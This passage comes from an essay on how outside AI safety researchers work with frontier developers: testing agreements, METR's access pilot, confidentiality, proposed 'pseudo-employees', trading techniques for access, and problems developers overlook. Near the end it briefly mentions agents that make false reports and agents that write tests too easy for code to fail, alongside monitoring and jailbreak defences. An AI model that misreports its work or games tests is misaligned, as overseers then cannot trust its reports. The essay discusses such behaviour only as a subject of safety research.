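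Testing agreements can provide the deepest access, often with strict conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. Testers may receive early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, and sometimes the full chain of thought. They sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before they publish. Even a tester's own findings count as confidential if they come from an unreleased model. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, whatever they find, but some decline.

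METR obtained better terms for a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their best internal models and to information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four had a right to approve the public report, but each could remove its own confidential information or withdraw without anyone outside finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts access to models and free use of them.

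Confidentiality also restricts what partial insiders can tell their own colleagues. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Under such rules, a doctoral student might be unable to discuss a project with most of their department.

Outside testing can improve a developer's safety techniques. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the American and British government institutes deep access to its safeguards, then redesigned those safeguards because of weaknesses the institutes found.

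Some safety researchers have proposed going further and creating "pseudo-employees", who would have a company laptop, a pass to the building and use of the best internal models, but no shares in the company. There is a precedent in banking, where some regulators work full-time in the offices of the banks they supervise. A developer would probably limit the number of pseudo-employees. For example, a limit of 5 per cent of staff would allow 250 at a company of 5,000. They would have to sign strict confidentiality agreements and could probably work with only one developer.

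| Route | Access gained | Freedom given up |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | A mentor, money for computing, knowledge of what the company wants | Some choice of topic |
| Joint paper | Results of experiments that an employee runs | Sole control over publication |
| Secondment | Internal systems for a few weeks | Probably the freedom to discuss much of what one saw |
| Testing agreement | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Often the right to publish without approval |
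| Pseudo-employment (proposed) | Most of what an employee has | Open discussion, and work with rival developers |

An outside researcher will often do best with a fellowship or a joint paper, because either one provides a colleague who can try the technique and explain what went wrong. Closer arrangements with a developer bring restrictions that are worth accepting mainly when the work depends on a system outsiders can't otherwise see.

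Partial insiders can still criticise the companies, and their freedom to do so openly may be their main advantage over employees. Researchers can easily overestimate how much criticism will harm their chances of getting access. Still, METR's experience suggests that even a well-known organisation with an unusually favourable agreement feels some pressure to be tactful.

### Trading techniques for access

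Outside researchers usually have to negotiate each special arrangement separately, and they have little to bargain with. One proposal is that they bargain with their techniques. Researchers now give developers datasets and methods for free because they want them used. If the developers want this work too, it seems fair to ask for something in return, such as access to their best internal models.

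In the strong form of the proposal, outsiders would continue to do work that developers want but keep the results secret. Later, when AI was speeding up research and access to the models mattered most, they would trade the results for that access. The proposal's author thinks this is a terrible idea. Outsiders may overestimate how much a developer wants their work, and if they ask too much, the developer will do without it. They would also face the disclosure paradox, since a developer can't judge a secret technique, although a group with an excellent record might persuade the developer to trade anyway. And the researchers would all have to withhold their work, because a developer has no reason to trade access for something that another group gives away.

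Much could be lost if a negotiation fails. Suppose a technique has a 20 per cent chance of adoption if its makers give it away, and a 5 per cent chance if they demand access in return. Demanding access is worthwhile only if the access would do more than three times as much good as the technique. Even if the negotiation succeeded, every model released in the meantime would lack the technique.

In the weak form, outsiders would work openly with a developer on something it wants and ask for model access for their whole organisation. They could then use the models for other projects, including ones the developer would never have commissioned. The author thinks this might work. A group that had helped improve a developer's monitors could reasonably argue that better tools would make it more useful, and no one would lose the technique if the developer refused.

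The weak form has its own problems. An organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill may start to avoid projects that would annoy the developer. The developer may worry about seeming to favour its friends, especially if a group's work is hard to explain to the public. A group that investigates whether developers are reckless has nothing to offer that developers would want, although the public may benefit most from such a group having good tools. That group would probably do better to ask governments to require developers to grant access.

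### Problems that developers don't ask about

Researchers who follow Shah's advice will mostly work on problems that developers already recognise. They may neglect problems that developers haven't noticed or would rather not face.

Google DeepMind became interested in jailbreak defences late. If every researcher had asked the company first and taken its early answer as final, it would have had less research to draw on once it wanted such defences.

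Developers may also plan less far ahead than outsiders can. Shah said the team usually plans for problems between three months and five years away, and doesn't try to foresee everything that might go wrong on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That is sensible for a busy team, but others will have to study the more distant problems.

Other findings are unwelcome at any time. If a study shows that a company should postpone a profitable launch, the people who could act on it may have strong reasons not to. If a researcher had asked them about the question beforehand, they might have said it wasn't a priority.

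The small number of developers makes this worse. If 100 research groups ask staff at the same five companies what would be useful, many will get similar answers and start similar projects. If there were hundreds of developers, an unusual idea would be more likely to appeal to at least one.

Besides the nonprofit's framework for monitoring AI systems, Shah praised other outside work, some of which developers might not have encouraged if researchers had asked them first. One paper on "observational scaling laws" showed how to forecast AI models' scores on particular benchmarks. Google DeepMind hadn't really been thinking about the subject, but the paper influenced a method for combining many benchmarks into a single measure of progress, which the company later developed with the research group Epoch AI. Shah also valued the research on monitoring models' chains of thought. No single paper stood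 out, and a researcher who had asked about any one of them might have been discouraged, even though together they were useful.

In the interview, Rob Wiblin said that some people do research hoping to persuade others later or to be useful in a different way. Shah agreed, and said that the advice covered only work meant for a company to use now. Research that explains a problem without solving it may help someone else solve it. Governments, auditors and insurers may also use work that developers ignore. For example, a study of how often agents make false reports could lead a government to require monitors, which would give developers a reason to adopt them.

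Almost any project might be needed one day, so researchers who justify their work this way are more convincing if they state who would use it and what would have to change first. Someone working on jailbreaks in 2023 could have said that developers would want defences once their models could give real help to criminals, and then watched for signs that this was happening. If a researcher can't name a likely user or describe the circumstances in which the work would matter, funders have less reason to support it.

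A research group can also divide its effort. The university group in the example could offer developers its script now and keep one student working on agents that write tests that are too easy for code to fail. The script would miss such agents, though the group's contact at the developer may not be worried about them yet.
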